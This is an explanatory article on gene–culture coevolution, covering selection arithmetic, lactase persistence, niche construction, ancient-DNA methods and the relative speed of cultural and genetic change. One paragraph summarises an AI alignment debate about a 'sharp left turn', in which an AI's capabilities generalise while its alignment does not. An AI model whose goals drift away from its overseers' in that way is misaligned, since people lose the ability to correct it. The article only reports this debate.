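# Gene–culture coevolution and whether culture escaped natural selection's feedback

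## Two inheritance systems and the claim that one escaped the other

Gene–culture coevolution is a process in which human culture changes which genes natural selection favours, and the changed genes in turn affect what people learn and pass on. The theory behind it, also called dual inheritance theory, starts from the fact that people inherit DNA from their parents, and also inherit skills, beliefs and customs from whoever they learn from. In the standard example, gene variants that let adults digest milk sugar became common where people kept dairy animals. A much older rival view holds that culture took over from natural selection long ago, and that people have built everything since with much the same bodies and brains.

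### How selection changes genes

An allele is a version of a gene, or of a single position in the DNA. Each person has two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and geneticists can measure how common an allele is by counting the copies in a population. Natural selection happens when carriers of one allele leave more descendants on average than carriers of another because of something the allele does. Genetic fitness is success in leaving gene copies to later generations, and inclusive fitness also counts the copies that relatives leave because of one's help.

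The selection coefficient, written *s*, is the proportional reproductive advantage that an allele gives per generation. Take a village of 500 people, with 1,000 copies of some gene, 100 of which are allele A. Let A have an *s* of 0.01, or 1%. If every other copy leaves one copy in the next generation, each A leaves 1.01 on average, so the 100 become 101 out of 1,001, and A's frequency creeps from 10% to about 10.09%. Nobody in the village would notice. But the ratio of A to everything else grows by the same factor each generation, like compound interest:

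p(n) / (1 − p(n)) = (1 + s)ⁿ × p(0) / (1 − p(0))

Here p(n) is the allele's frequency after n generations. To get from 10% to 50%, the ratio must grow ninefold, which at 1% per generation takes about 220 generations, or some 6,000 years. Steady selection in one direction is called directional selection, and when it brings a rare allele to high frequency, geneticists call the process a selective sweep.

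Allele frequencies also change by chance, because some people have no children for reasons unrelated to their genes. Geneticists call this drift. In a village of 500, drift would typically move the frequency of A by about one percentage point per generation, ten times the effect of selection. Among half a million people, it would typically move the frequency by only about 0.03 points, which is less than the effect of selection.

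### Culture, and the loop between the two

In this field, culture means information that affects behaviour and that people acquire from others by teaching, imitation or other social learning. Mesoudi (2024), in *Cultural Evolution*, includes beliefs, skills, norms, languages and the rules of institutions. Other animals also have culture in this sense, but human culture is distinctive because it changes fast and builds up, as Bentley and O'Brien (2012) explain in *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information*. One generation learns a way of doing something, improves it slightly and passes on the improved version, which lasts until someone betters it. Over enough generations, this process, called cumulative culture, produces things that no one could have invented alone.

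In this feedback loop, a cultural practice changes the environment in which people live and reproduce, a process biologists call niche construction. The changed environment alters which alleles help people survive and reproduce, and selection shifts the frequencies of those alleles. The resulting changes in bodies and minds then affect how people learn, use or spread culture.

*The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* (Whitehead, Laland and colleagues, 2019) describes an example in British great tits that includes nearly every step of the process. British householders put out seed for birds far more than the Dutch do. Tits learn from one another how to get at feeders, so the habit can spread quickly through a population. Genomic comparisons of British and Dutch tits suggest selection on genes that shape the beak, and the birds that use feeders have larger beaks, perhaps because these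 crack the seeds better. Larger-beaked birds may also be more likely to spread knowledge of feeders because of their place in the flock's social network, in which case the genetic change would in turn help the habit spread. This last step is the most speculative, as is typical of the field.

*Not by Selection Alone* (Kasser, Lala and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways genes can affect culture in humans. Genes can bias what people are inclined to learn, and they can change how much a practice benefits those who follow it. For example, a dairy herd is worth more to a family that can drink the milk. Yet most research concerns the effect of culture on genes. Kasser and colleagues note that definitions of coevolution seem to have relaxed the requirement for a return effect, and Whitehead and colleagues use the term whether or not there is one. It therefore helps to have a separate term, "genetic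 response", for a change in gene frequencies that a cultural practice causes. Finding a genetic response does not establish that the genetic change affected culture in turn.

### How the two inheritances differ

A child gets a fixed set of genes from two people at conception, but acquires culture from many people over a whole life. Fogarty and Otto (2024), in *Signatures of selection with cultural interference*, distinguish vertical transmission (parent to child), horizontal transmission (between peers) and oblique transmission (from older people outside the family to younger ones). Learners are also selective, and may follow the majority or copy people who seem successful or have prestige.

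People can also correct cultural errors faster than natural selection removes genetic ones. A farmer who learned a bad way of storing grain can drop it next season, but a population loses a harmful allele mainly because its carriers die early or have fewer children, which takes generations. Mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful, whereas a new technique is usually somebody's attempt to solve a problem.

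All this usually makes culture change faster than genes. But Whitehead and colleagues point out that traditions passed from parent to child can be very stable, and that conformity can keep a whole population following a habit after conditions have changed.

A practice passed only from parent to child also becomes rarer if it reduces the number of surviving children, while one passed between peers can spread even if the people who follow it have no children. *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution* cites a model in which a trait that lowers fertility and raises survival spreads to everyone under some modes of transmission.

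Some doubt that "inheritance" is the right word for culture. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* gives the example of two colleagues who send a theory back and forth, each revising it in response to the other's comments. Influence runs both ways, so neither is the other's cultural parent, and there is no simple way to count anyone's cultural offspring. The objection seems right for conversation between equals, but it is weaker for a child learning a language or an apprentice learning to make a bow, where nearly all the influence runs one way.

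### Where the theory came from

Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, two geneticists at Stanford, published the first mathematical models of cultural evolution in 1973. Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues (2024), in *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution*, trace the pair's motive to public claims that genes determine intelligence. Relatives teach one another as well as sharing genes, so calculations that leave out teaching will attribute its effects to DNA. In one of the two models, children learned from their parents and from the wider group. The other used randomly chosen adoptive parents to separate genetic from cultural transmission, and was used to calculate how alike parents, children and siblings should be when both operate.

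Charles Lumsden and the biologist Edward O. Wilson followed in 1981 with *Genes, Mind, and Culture*, which put more weight on the genes. They argued that inherited biases in how minds develop make people more likely to adopt some cultural options than others. Wilson had written in 1978 that genes hold culture on a leash. Robert Boyd, an anthropologist, and Peter Richerson, a human ecologist, began publishing models the same year and set out their approach in a book in 1985. They added more psychology, especially the biases by which people choose whom and what to copy. In their models, the genes' hold on culture could loosen enough for culture to lead people towards behaviour that lowers their genetic fitness.

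### The claim of escape

The idea that culture escaped natural selection entirely goes back to Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin. In *The origin of human races and the antiquity of man* (1864), Wallace argued that the human mind had freed the body from the external conditions that modify other species. People in a cold country, for example, can make coats rather than evolve thicker fur as bears would.

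The claim has several modern versions. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould said in 2000 that there had been "no biological change in humans in 40,000 or 50,000 years", and that people had built all of culture and civilisation "with the same body and brain". Discover's *Human Evolution in the Modern Age* (2022) quotes him and reports that most evolutionary biologists now disagree. The geneticist Steve Jones told PBS, for *Are We Still Evolving?*, that human evolution in the developed world is "genuinely over", because about 98% of babies there live long enough to reproduce and family sizes vary little. David Attenborough made the same point about babies in 2013 and added that "our evolutionary process is now cultural", which Public Radio East's *Attenborough's Muddled Thinking Can't Stop Human Evolution* (2013) criticised. Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood make the most careful recent version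 of the claim in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*. They accept that genes and culture coevolve, but argue that culture is increasingly bypassing genetic evolution and that the main channel of human inheritance is shifting from genes to culture.

The claim that humans have stopped evolving is false if taken literally. Mark Stoneking, a molecular anthropologist, observes in the National Humanities Center's *Does Culture Prevent or Drive Human Evolution?* (2009) that allele frequencies always change, if only through drift and migration. The claim therefore has to be about natural selection, and Stoneking disputes that version too. He argues that culture only partly shields people from selection, since diseases such as malaria still kill people who lack genetic resistance, and that culture also creates selection, as dairying did by favoring adults who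 could digest milk. He leaves open whether culture has been the main force in recent human evolution.

The milk example refutes only half of what Gould said, because it shows that there has been biological change but not that people needed a different brain to build cities or do algebra. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar distinction in the PBS article. He says that selection went on changing simple traits such as eye colour, but had too little time to produce a complex one, such as a new cognitive ability.

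A debate about artificial intelligence rests on a version of the claim that culture escaped natural selection. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", when an AI's capabilities generalise far beyond its training but its alignment does not. He argues partly from the example of humans, who reached the Moon without being bred for rocketry. Pope replies in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that human abilities leapt because culture began to carry learning from one generation to the next. Soares credits natural selection with producing the general intelligence behind the leap, while Pope stresses culture, but on both accounts people gained their later abilities without selection for each one.

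### Three questions inside the claim

"Culture escaped natural selection" runs together three questions with separate answers.

1. Did genes respond to culture?
2. Did they respond fast enough, and in the traits that produce capability?
3. Did genetic fitness decide which culture spread?

Even if genes did respond to culture, the response might be confined to guts, blood and skin, and have nothing to do with why people can build aircraft. Or it might have reached the brain, and quickly, so that each advance in toolmaking favoured better learners. Even then, genetic change could follow cultural change without directing it, if people adopted new tools, creeds and family sizes because their neighbours had them, whatever the effect on their number of grandchildren.

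Conversely, natural selection could act strongly on culture while genes hardly changed, if people with better ways of farming raised more children and taught them those ways. So even a long list of alleles that changed after farming began is evidence only about whether genes responded, not about whether selection still acted on culture.

### Reading selection from DNA

To study ancient DNA, researchers drill powder from old bones or teeth, sequence the fragments that survive, and date the remains, often by radiocarbon. With enough individuals from successive periods, they can track changes in an allele's frequency that earlier work had to infer from living people. Migration is the main source of error because it can shift frequencies without any selection, as it did when farmers from Anatolia brought their alleles into Europe. Researchers therefore estimate how much of each later population's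 ancestry came from each earlier group, and test whether the allele's frequency changed by more than mixing and drift would predict. DNA survives best in cold and dry places, and laboratories have sampled Europe far more densely than most other regions, so the absence of a signal in Africa or South Asia may only reflect a lack of samples.

Researchers use genome-wide association studies to look for alleles that influence a trait in people alive today. They measure the trait, say height, in many thousands of people, read each person's DNA at hundreds of thousands of positions or more, and test at every position whether carriers of one allele tend to be taller. With so many tests, some associations will appear by chance, so the usual threshold is a p-value below 5 in 100 million. For most complex traits, the result is a long list of alleles with tiny effects. But an associated allele may not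 affect the trait. It may sit near the one that does, or it may be common in a group with a different upbringing, in which case a cultural difference can look genetic. In the standard example, a study of chopstick use in a mixed city would find many associated alleles, all of them merely common among people of East Asian descent.

A polygenic score adds up such a list for one person. It multiplies the number of copies the person carries at each position (0, 1 or 2) by the allele's estimated effect, then sums the results. Someone with two copies of an allele worth 0.3 cm of height and one copy of an allele worth −0.1 cm scores 0.5 cm on those two positions. Researchers can compute the same sum for ancient skeletons and see whether the average rose or fell over millennia, which may reveal selection too weak to detect at any single position. But the effects are estimated from living people in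 modern surroundings, and scores predict less well the further a population's ancestry is from that of the original study. The problem is worst for behaviour. A years-of-schooling score for a farmer who died 5,000 years before there were schools describes which alleles the farmer carried, but it can't show what those alleles did in a Neolithic village.

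## How a cultural practice changes selection on genes

A practice changes selection on an allele by changing how many of the allele's carriers benefit from it. In the simplest model, with one allele and one practice, carriers who follow the practice have a reproductive advantage *b*, carriers who don't have a disadvantage *c*, and people without the allele do equally well either way. An allele for digesting milk might work like this if it helped feed carriers who kept cows and made other carriers waste a little energy on an enzyme they never used.

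### A threshold for the allele

Let a fraction *q* of the population follow the practice, and suppose for now that carriers are no more likely to follow it than anyone else. Then a fraction *q* of the carriers gain *b*, and the remaining 1 − *q* lose *c*. The allele's average advantage, which is its selection coefficient, is therefore:

s = qb − (1 − q)c

The allele spreads when *s* is above zero, and a little rearranging turns that into a condition on the practice:

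q > c / (b + c)

Take a benefit of 5% and a cost of 0.5%. The threshold is 0.5 divided by 5.5, or about 9%.

| Share of people who follow the practice | Selection coefficient of the allele |
|---|---|
| 5% | −0.23% |
| 9.1% | 0 |
| 20% | +0.6% |
| 50% | +2.25% |
| 100% | +5% |

If a practice grows from 5% of the population to 20%, perhaps because people copy a prestigious neighbour, the allele stops declining and starts to spread. If the practice falls out of fashion, the allele declines again. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the allele's harm to its benefit. If the two are equal, more than half the population must follow the practice for the allele to spread. If the allele does no harm, it spreads with any number of followers, though selection is weak when there are few.

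Some practices also affect people who don't follow them. Feldman and Laland (1996), in *Gene-culture coevolutionary theory*, describe West African farmers who cut down trees to grow yams. Rain collects in pools on the cleared ground, mosquitoes breed there, and the extra malaria favours the sickle-cell allele, because one copy gives some protection. The mosquitoes bite the farmers' neighbours too, so *q* affects the strength of selection on everybody in the village, and it hardly matters whether the carriers cut down trees themselves. The simple formula also fails here because people with two copies of the allele often suffer from anaemia. As the allele becomes more common, more of its copies end up in such people, and its frequency stops rising well short of 100%.

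### When families pass on the practice too

Children get alleles and habits from the same parents, so carriers may well follow a practice more often than non-carriers. The *q* in the formula must then be the share of carriers who follow the practice. Suppose only 5% of a population keeps dairy animals, but 30% of carriers do. With the same fitness effects as before, *s* is 1.15%, and the allele spreads even though the practice is rarer in the population than the 9% threshold.

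To track such associations, modellers count people by genotype and habit together, and call each combination a phenogenotype. Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza's model of milk use has six, because a person can have two, one or no copies of the milk-digesting allele and can be a milk user or a non-user. For every possible pairing of parents, the modeller works out the children's genotypes by the ordinary rules of inheritance, and uses a second rule for the chance that the children take up milk, given what their parents do. To get the six frequencies in the next generation, the modeller weights these results by how common each pairing is and how well each kind of child survives.

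Feldman and Laland report that the allele's spread depended critically on how likely milk users' children were to become users themselves. When this was very likely, a significant survival advantage was often enough to make the allele common within 300 generations, roughly as long as some populations have relied on milk. When many of the users' children gave up milk, the allele needed a very strong advantage to spread, and under a broad range of conditions it failed to spread despite being useful. The allele's starting frequency also made a large difference.

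Fidelity matters so much because losses compound over generations. If each child of milk users keeps the habit with a probability of 99%, and nobody learns it from outside the family, about 90% of the lines of descent still use milk after ten generations. At 90% the figure is 35%, and at 50% it is about 0.1%. The people in the other lines may still carry the allele, but it doesn't benefit them. If the children of non-users learn the habit from neighbours, however, *q* can stay high and the allele can keep its advantage even when many families stop using milk.

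In this model, culture usually slowed the genetic response. In some other models, gene–culture dynamics are faster and stronger than conventional evolution. Bolhuis, Brown and colleagues (2011) describe this as typical in *Darwin in Mind*, but it is not a general rule. The effect depends largely on what people do and how they pass it on.

Kumm, Laland and Feldman modelled populations in which many parents prefer sons and kill, abandon or neglect daughters (Feldman and Laland also describe the model). If parents have further children to replace the daughters they lose, men outnumber women and some sons never find a partner. Parents whose genes make them likelier to conceive daughters then have more grandchildren, and the sex ratio at birth shifts towards girls. If parents instead aim for a fixed ratio of sons to daughters and don't replace the children they lose, those who tend to conceive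 sons lose fewer children, and the ratio at birth shifts towards boys. The same prejudice therefore changes the genes in opposite directions, depending on the rule parents follow. Selection can also be very strong. Parents who want three sons for every daughter but conceive equal numbers of each keep only four of every six children, so they have two-thirds of the fitness of impartial parents.

### Alleles that ride along with a practice

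An allele can also spread because of a practice that it does nothing to produce. *Cultural and Biological Evolutionary Processes, Selection for a Trait under Complex Transmission* (Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza, 1976) models a skill that children learn from one parent. In one version, skilled people survive better, every child taught by a skilled parent learns the skill, and genes affect neither survival nor learning. Two alleles, A and a, start out equally common. By historical accident, 90% of people with two copies of A have the skill, compared with 50% of people with one copy and 10% of people with none.

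If the skill raises survival by half, A rises from 50% to 54% in one generation because more of its carriers happened to be skilled. The association between A and the skill then weakens quickly, because a child gets genes from both parents but the skill from only one. By the time everyone is skilled, A has levelled off at about 57%. This gain of about 7 percentage points follows from the paper's equations, although Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza give a gain of at least 15 for this example. The shift is permanent, and a geneticist who didn't know about the skill could easily take it as evidence that A was useful.

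They also let genes affect learning. If only skilled parents can have skilled children and the skill is an advantage, both alleles can persist in a stable balance only when people with one copy of each are the best learners. The skill must also raise survival enough to make up for the losses from imperfect teaching. If people with one copy of each allele learn from a skilled parent 80% of the time and everyone else does so 70% of the time, the skill must raise survival by more than a third. Otherwise it dies out, along with any selection on the alleles.

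In *Signatures of selection with cultural interference*, Fogarty and Otto work out how the evidence of selection in DNA would change if an allele and a cultural practice were passed on together over generations. They consider two ways this could happen. Children might tend to copy whichever parent is genetically more like them at a particular gene, or the allele itself might incline children towards or away from a practice. For example, variants of a smell-receptor gene make coriander taste soapy to some people, which could affect who learns to cook with it.

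In simulations where a cultural practice raises fitness by 10% and an allele has no effect on fitness, the allele can still become more common as the practice spreads. The DNA on either side of the allele spreads with it, because neighbouring parts of a chromosome tend to be inherited together, and genetic variation in the region falls. Geneticists use this loss of variation to detect selection. They would probably infer a soft sweep, in which a favoured allele becomes more common on several different stretches of surrounding DNA at once. In the simulations, however, the practice arose only once and nothing favoured the allele directly.

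How often this happens is unclear. If the association depends on children copying the parent who resembles them, it lasts only when they very rarely copy the other parent. Fogarty and Otto think people are unlikely to be so exact, so a practice transmitted this way would need a strong advantage to have a noticeable effect on genes. Alleles that bias what children learn are more plausible candidates because they can spread along with a practice under a much wider range of conditions. But Fogarty and Otto do not identify a human gene that spread this way, and both mechanisms assume that children learn from their parents. A practice that spreads freely among unrelated people would soon lose its association with any particular allele.

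Culture can also make selection less efficient. A helpful new mutation begins in one person, whose family may have a poor way of finding food. If the family's descendants tend to inherit the mutation and the poor practice together, the mutation may die out with them. Other mutations arise in families with the better practice, but when children copy the parent who resembles them, the net effect is that fewer helpful alleles spread through the whole population, and those that do take longer. An allele that biases learning is more likely to spread if it inclines its carriers towards the better practice, and less likely if it inclines them against it. Genome scans could therefore miss some real selection, as well as detect selection that never happened. Fogarty and Otto suggest that data on both practices and alleles through time could help to separate the explanations.

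### Practices that outlast the people who follow them

In the models so far, a practice affects selection immediately, but a cleared forest may stay open long after the last farmer has left. John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman made such lasting changes central to niche-construction theory, which they set out in a 2003 book. Laland, Matthews and Feldman discuss altered surroundings as a further kind of inheritance, called ecological inheritance, in *An introduction to niche construction theory* (2016). Young beavers, for instance, inherit their parents' genes but also grow up beside a dam and a lake that may be older than any living beaver.

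Suppose selection depends on the average share of people who followed the practice over the last ten generations, as it might if land took that long to change. The allele still has a 5% advantage when that average is 100% and a 0.5% disadvantage when it is zero. If everyone takes up the practice at once, the average in the first generation is only 10%, so the allele's advantage is 0.05%, and it reaches the full 5% in the tenth generation. If everyone then gives up the practice, the allele keeps spreading for another nine generations, or roughly 250 years, because the average stays above the threshold. Niche-construction models contain such delays, including inertia, when a population is slow to respond to new selection, and momentum, when it keeps evolving in the old direction after the cause has gone. A gap between the dates of a practice and of a genetic change is therefore weak evidence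 against a link between them.

The theory also distinguishes practices that create new selection from practices that counteract existing selection. Suppose the climate cools, and an allele for keeping warm gives a 2% advantage to people without coats and none to people with them. If 95% of people wear coats, the allele's average advantage is 0.1%. The same people may do both, as when migrants create selection for keeping warm by moving somewhere cold, then counteract it by learning to sew warm clothes.

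None of this is very controversial. The dispute is about a larger claim by Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman that niche construction is a second major participant in evolution, after natural selection, and "requires a reformulation of evolutionary theory". In *Niche Markets*, a sceptical review of their book, Manning and Godfray (2004) called these claims bold. Ten years later, Laland and four sceptics co-wrote a paper to identify where they disagreed.

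In *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014), the sceptics define evolution as change in the frequency of DNA sequences, caused by four processes: natural selection, drift, mutation and migration. Dairy farming changed the frequency of milk-digesting alleles through natural selection, much as a change in climate might have done. They argue that dairy farming was therefore a cause of selection, and that listing it beside selection is a category error. They add that selection consistently retains whatever raises fitness, whereas niche construction is not consistent in this way. For example, parasites competing inside a host may exploit the host so fast that it dies sooner.

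Laland replies that niche construction differs from a change in climate because genes or learning guide how organisms change their surroundings, and the size of the change depends on how many of them are doing it, often over many generations. This produces dynamics that an outside change does not. He also argues that niche construction usually benefits the constructor in the short term, since organisms that altered their surroundings at random would not survive. No genes for dairy farming had to spread before people could take it up, so an account that begins with selection on the milk allele omits the earlier adoption of dairy farming.

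Laland and the sceptics also disagree about the history of the research. Laland points out that biologists working within the standard theory long favoured the idea that milk-digesting alleles spread before dairying did, and he credits researchers sympathetic to his approach with showing that dairying came first. The sceptics answer that the standard theory explains this order of events just as well, so the mistaken hypothesis does not discredit it.

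All five agree that standard theory can handle niche construction, and that the newer theory makes no prediction that biologists could not in principle have derived from the older one. They disagree about which causes should be called evolutionary processes and which framework leads researchers to better questions. The sceptics seem right that niche construction doesn't play the same role as selection, but Laland makes a fair point that few people model delayed effects until a theory draws attention to them. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* takes a middle position, in which niche construction can be an evolutionary process for the thing constructed, if that thing is heritable non-genetically, but is only a cause of evolution in other traits. On this view, the spread of dairying could itself count as evolution, but it was a source of selection on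 the milk-digesting allele. The answer to whether genes responded to culture is the same under all three positions.

### Culture's effects on drift and migration

Culture can alter gene frequencies through drift and migration as well as selection. Kasser and colleagues call work that looks only at selection "narrow" gene–culture coevolution, and propose a "broad" version that includes all three. Their main reason is that selection seems to account for rather little of the overall change in human allele frequencies. They cite an analysis by Simon and Coop in which drift and the arrival of newcomers, especially steppe herders, explain nearly all the change in Europe over the last 5,000 years. Culture may well have contributed to that change too, if wagons and horse riding helped the herders spread.

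Culture affects drift largely by changing population size. Farming can feed more people than foraging, and drift is weaker in larger populations. Culture affects migration through boats, trade routes, language barriers and rules about whether husbands or wives move when they marry.

The broad definition includes many more cases, but they bear less directly on whether people adapted genetically to their culture. For example, when traders have children on distant islands, culture changes gene frequencies there, even if no allele spreads because it is useful. Kasser and colleagues exclude cases where culture and genes are only inherited together. A language and a set of alleles that both pass from parents to children may end up with similar geographic distributions simply because the same families carried both. That alone is not coevolution, even in the broad sense, because neither has influenced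 the other.

Their main example of migration is the Kula, a ring of gift exchange among islands off the eastern tip of Papua New Guinea, which the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski described in 1922. Islanders exchange shell necklaces and armbands with partners on either side of them in the ring, and other goods and people have travelled the same routes. Men traditionally made most of the voyages. If they fathered children along the way, the islands should resemble one another more in the Y chromosome, which passes from father to son, than in mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child.

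According to Kasser and colleagues, van Oven and co-workers found that mitochondrial DNA differed between Kula islands roughly as distance would predict, while the Y chromosome was much more uniform. Marriage customs probably don't explain this, because in the few societies of the region with records, wives moved to their husbands' communities, which should have mixed the mitochondrial DNA instead.

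A second study, by Liu and colleagues, compared the whole genomes of 192 people from 15 groups. Islands inside the ring shared more stretches of DNA from common ancestors than islands outside it, which fits the idea that the exchange helped to spread genes. But the sharing goes back thousands of years, well before the earliest archaeological evidence of the Kula. The ring may have grown out of a much older trading network that had already mixed the islands' populations. Liu and colleagues suggest that kinship between the islands may also have encouraged the exchange, which then renewed those ties.

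## How fast genes can follow cultural change

An allele that a cultural practice favours still needs time to spread, and the practice may not last long enough. Over n generations of steady selection, its odds (its ratio to the alternatives) grow by a factor of (1 + s)ⁿ, which for small *s* is almost the same as eˢⁿ, where e is about 2.718. An allele at 1% has odds of 1 to 99, and at 50% its odds are even. The odds must therefore grow 99-fold, which takes:

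n = ln(99) / s ≈ 4.6 / s

| Advantage per copy (s) | Generations from 1% to 50% | Years, at 28 per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 115 | 3,200 |
| 0.86% | 530 | 15,000 |
| 0.43% | 1,070 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 4,600 | 129,000 |

The climb from 50% to 99% takes as long again, because the odds must grow another 99-fold.

The 0.86% figure is the median selection coefficient for the alleles with the clearest evidence of selection in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026). But the coefficient measures the advantage of two copies over none, so the odds grow by a factor of only e^(s/2) each generation. The median advantage per copy is therefore 0.43%, and the time is about 30,000 years, more than twice as long as people have farmed.

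Geneticists also use the formula to estimate *s* from two frequencies and a date. *Prioritizing natural-selection signals from the deep-sequencing genomic data* does this for Tibetan highlanders, assuming that selection began when their ancestors separated from those of the Han Chinese, 9,000 to 15,000 years ago. A date of 15,000 years ago gives an *s* three-fifths as large as a date of 9,000 years ago.

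### Dominance, new mutations and old variation

The table assumes that a second copy of the allele helps as much as the first, which is often not true. If two copies raise reproduction by 4% and one copy gives half that benefit, the allele takes about 6,400 years to go from 1% to 50%. If one copy gives the full benefit (a dominant allele), it takes about 3,900 years. If one copy gives no benefit (a recessive allele), it takes about 72,000 years, because at a frequency of 1% only one person in 10,000 has two copies.

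Dominant alleles spread slowly once they are common, as Kreiner (2025) explains in *The genetic architecture and spatiotemporal dynamics of adaptation across human‐modified landscapes*. The main Eurasian allele for digesting milk is dominant. In *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, Kerdoncuff, Marohn and colleagues (2025) found it in 67.5% of gene copies among the Gujjar, a herding people in Pakistan, which is enough for 90% of people to digest milk. About two-thirds of the remaining copies are in people who can already digest milk, so selection has little effect on those copies.

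The table also assumes that the allele already exists. A new mutation starts as one copy in one person, and even a helpful one will probably disappear by chance, as *Selective Sweeps Under Dominance and Inbreeding* notes. As a rule of thumb, its chance of surviving is about 2s, so an allele with a 1% advantage dies out about 98 times in 100.

Suppose only one particular change to the DNA will do, and it happens once in every 100 million copies. In a population of 10,000, a mutation that survives would appear about once in 250,000 generations. In a population of six million, Bentley and O'Brien's rough figure for the whole world just before farming, it would appear about once in 400 generations, or 12,000 years. Population growth therefore shortens the wait, as would having many different mutations with the same effect.

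A population need not wait for a new mutation if the useful allele is already fairly common, perhaps because it was harmless or once useful for something else. *Soft Sweeps Are the Dominant Mode of Adaptation in the Human Genome* concludes that most of its candidate cases of selection began with existing variation. *On the Unfounded Enthusiasm for Soft Selective Sweeps III* objects that "soft sweep" is a vague label for several processes that leave similar patterns in DNA, including selection on several new mutations at once.

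Ancient DNA gives more direct evidence. About a third of the favoured alleles that Akbari and colleagues found are the original versions of the gene, and another third are roughly ten times older than they would be if selection had favoured them steadily from the start. Selection on these alleles must have begun, or changed, long after they arose.

### Traits built from many genes

Height, blood pressure and most behavioural traits depend on thousands of positions in the DNA, and selection on such a trait can change its average in the very next generation. Animal breeders predict the change with the breeder's equation:

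R = h²S

Here S is the difference between the average of the parents, weighted by how many children they have, and the average of their whole generation. It is not the same as the selection coefficient *s*. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from the additive effects of alleles. R is the change in the average from one generation to the next. If parents are on average 0.5 cm taller than their whole generation and the heritability of height is 0.4, the next generation will be on average 0.2 cm taller. After 25 such generations, or 700 years, people would be 5 cm taller.

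The response can start at once because tall and short people already exist. No single allele has to go far, either. Imagine 10,000 positions with equal effects on height, each with the taller allele at 50%. If every one of these alleles rises to 50.35%, the average genetic value for height rises by a full standard deviation. (About two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.)

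Selection often favours an intermediate value of a trait, and a new practice may shift that optimum. *When should adaptation arise from a polygenic response* (Milligan, Hayward and Sella, 2025) presents a model in which the population's average then closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each generation. That fraction is V_A/V_S, where V_A is the genetic variance of the trait and V_S is smaller when selection against departures from the optimum is stronger. If the fraction is 2%, half the gap closes in about 1,000 years and half of what remains in the next 1,000. *Polygenic adaptation after a sudden change in environment* describes a much longer phase after this rapid one, in which a few of the alleles affecting the trait eventually reach a frequency of 100%.

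*How fast is fisheries-induced evolution?* adds that responses can also slow down because selection uses up genetic variation. That matters less for traits with thousands of contributing alleles, whose frequencies barely change.

Bolhuis and colleagues cite a review of selection in 62 species, in which the median strength of selection would move a trait by one standard deviation in 25 generations. That rate requires a heritability of about 0.25 and constant selection. They infer that people could evolve significantly within a few hundred years. But the largest changes in polygenic scores in the ancient DNA from Europe and the Near East are mostly about one standard deviation in 10,000 years, more than ten times slower. Selection on people was probably weaker than in the typical animal study, or changed direction more often.

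The breeder's equation covers only traits that already vary. It can't be used to estimate how long a new organ or mental faculty would take to evolve, so it doesn't refute Pinker's argument that there was too little time for a complex new ability. But people already differ in how well they learn and remember, and selection could raise the average without producing anything new.

### Measuring the speed of culture

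In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) compared 573 rates of change in artefacts and buildings with 503 rates of change in animal bodies. The cultural data came mostly from North American archaeology and included the width of stone points, the thickness of pots and the length of Iroquois longhouses. The rates are in darwins, and one darwin is a change by a factor of e in a million years. If pots thinned from 8 mm to 7 mm over 200 years, the rate would be ln(8/7) divided by 0.0002 million years, or about 670 darwins.

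Both kinds of rate fall as the interval between measurements grows. Over a long interval, increases and decreases cancel out, and function limits how far a trait can change, since an arrowhead can't keep getting wider for ever. Perreault therefore fitted a line to each set of rates and compared the lines at the same interval.

| Interval | Animal bodies (darwins) | Artefacts (darwins) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
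| 1 year | 14,707 | 21,989 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years | 61 | 349 | 5.7 |

Over 1,000 years, the typical artefact measurement changed by 42% and the typical animal one by 6%.

Some of the fall in rates may be a statistical illusion. In *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024) point out that measurement error doesn't shrink when the interval does, so dividing it by a short time produces a high rate. They shuffled the amounts of change among the time intervals in five biological datasets and got almost the same pattern. In the largest dataset, a model fitted to the shuffled data explained 85.6% of the variation in the real rates, compared with 86.9% for a model fitted to the real data.

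They didn't test Perreault's artefacts, but the same problem could easily affect those measurements. A 2% error in the average thickness of a set of pots would look like a change of nearly 20,000 darwins over one year, close to the whole cultural rate in the table, but only 20 darwins over 1,000 years. The ratio of 5.7 is therefore much more trustworthy than the ratio of 1.5.

This estimate of how much faster culture changes may also be too low. When a style changes very fast, archaeologists may not recognise that the new one descends from the old, or may think that new people had arrived. Some of the short-term changes in animals may reflect diet or weather instead of genes. Many of the animals also breed within months, whereas people take decades. When Perreault recalculated the rates per generation, using 20 years for humans, culture changed faster over every interval. However, all the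 cultural data are sizes of objects, and Perreault doubts that they can represent norms or institutions. The results are also far from Pope's estimate that culture is 100,000 times faster.

A later study seemed to contradict Perreault. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, evolutionary biologist Armand Leroi and colleagues tracked traits such as loud guitars and engine power in 17,094 American pop hits, 2,210 car models, 2,203 novels and 170,577 medical articles. On average, these traits changed about as fast as those of animals such as Darwin's finches and moths. They fluctuated with fashion, but their long-run averages moved slowly.

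In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Perreault objected that the animals had generations of about a year. Leroi replied that pop songs do too, if a song's offspring are the songs it inspires, but agreed that even the slowest of the cultural objects changed faster than human biology. Perreault's comparison is the right one for gene–culture coevolution, because the genes that must adapt to culture are human. Fifty years is about 50 generations for a moth and fewer than two for us. Leroi had no data on computers or phones, but expects that they change much faster.

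*Cultural Evolution as a Non-Stationary Stochastic Process* (2016) suggests measuring cultural time by the number of interactions between people, since larger populations have more of them per year. This might explain why culture seems to accelerate, but it doesn't give genes more time to respond.

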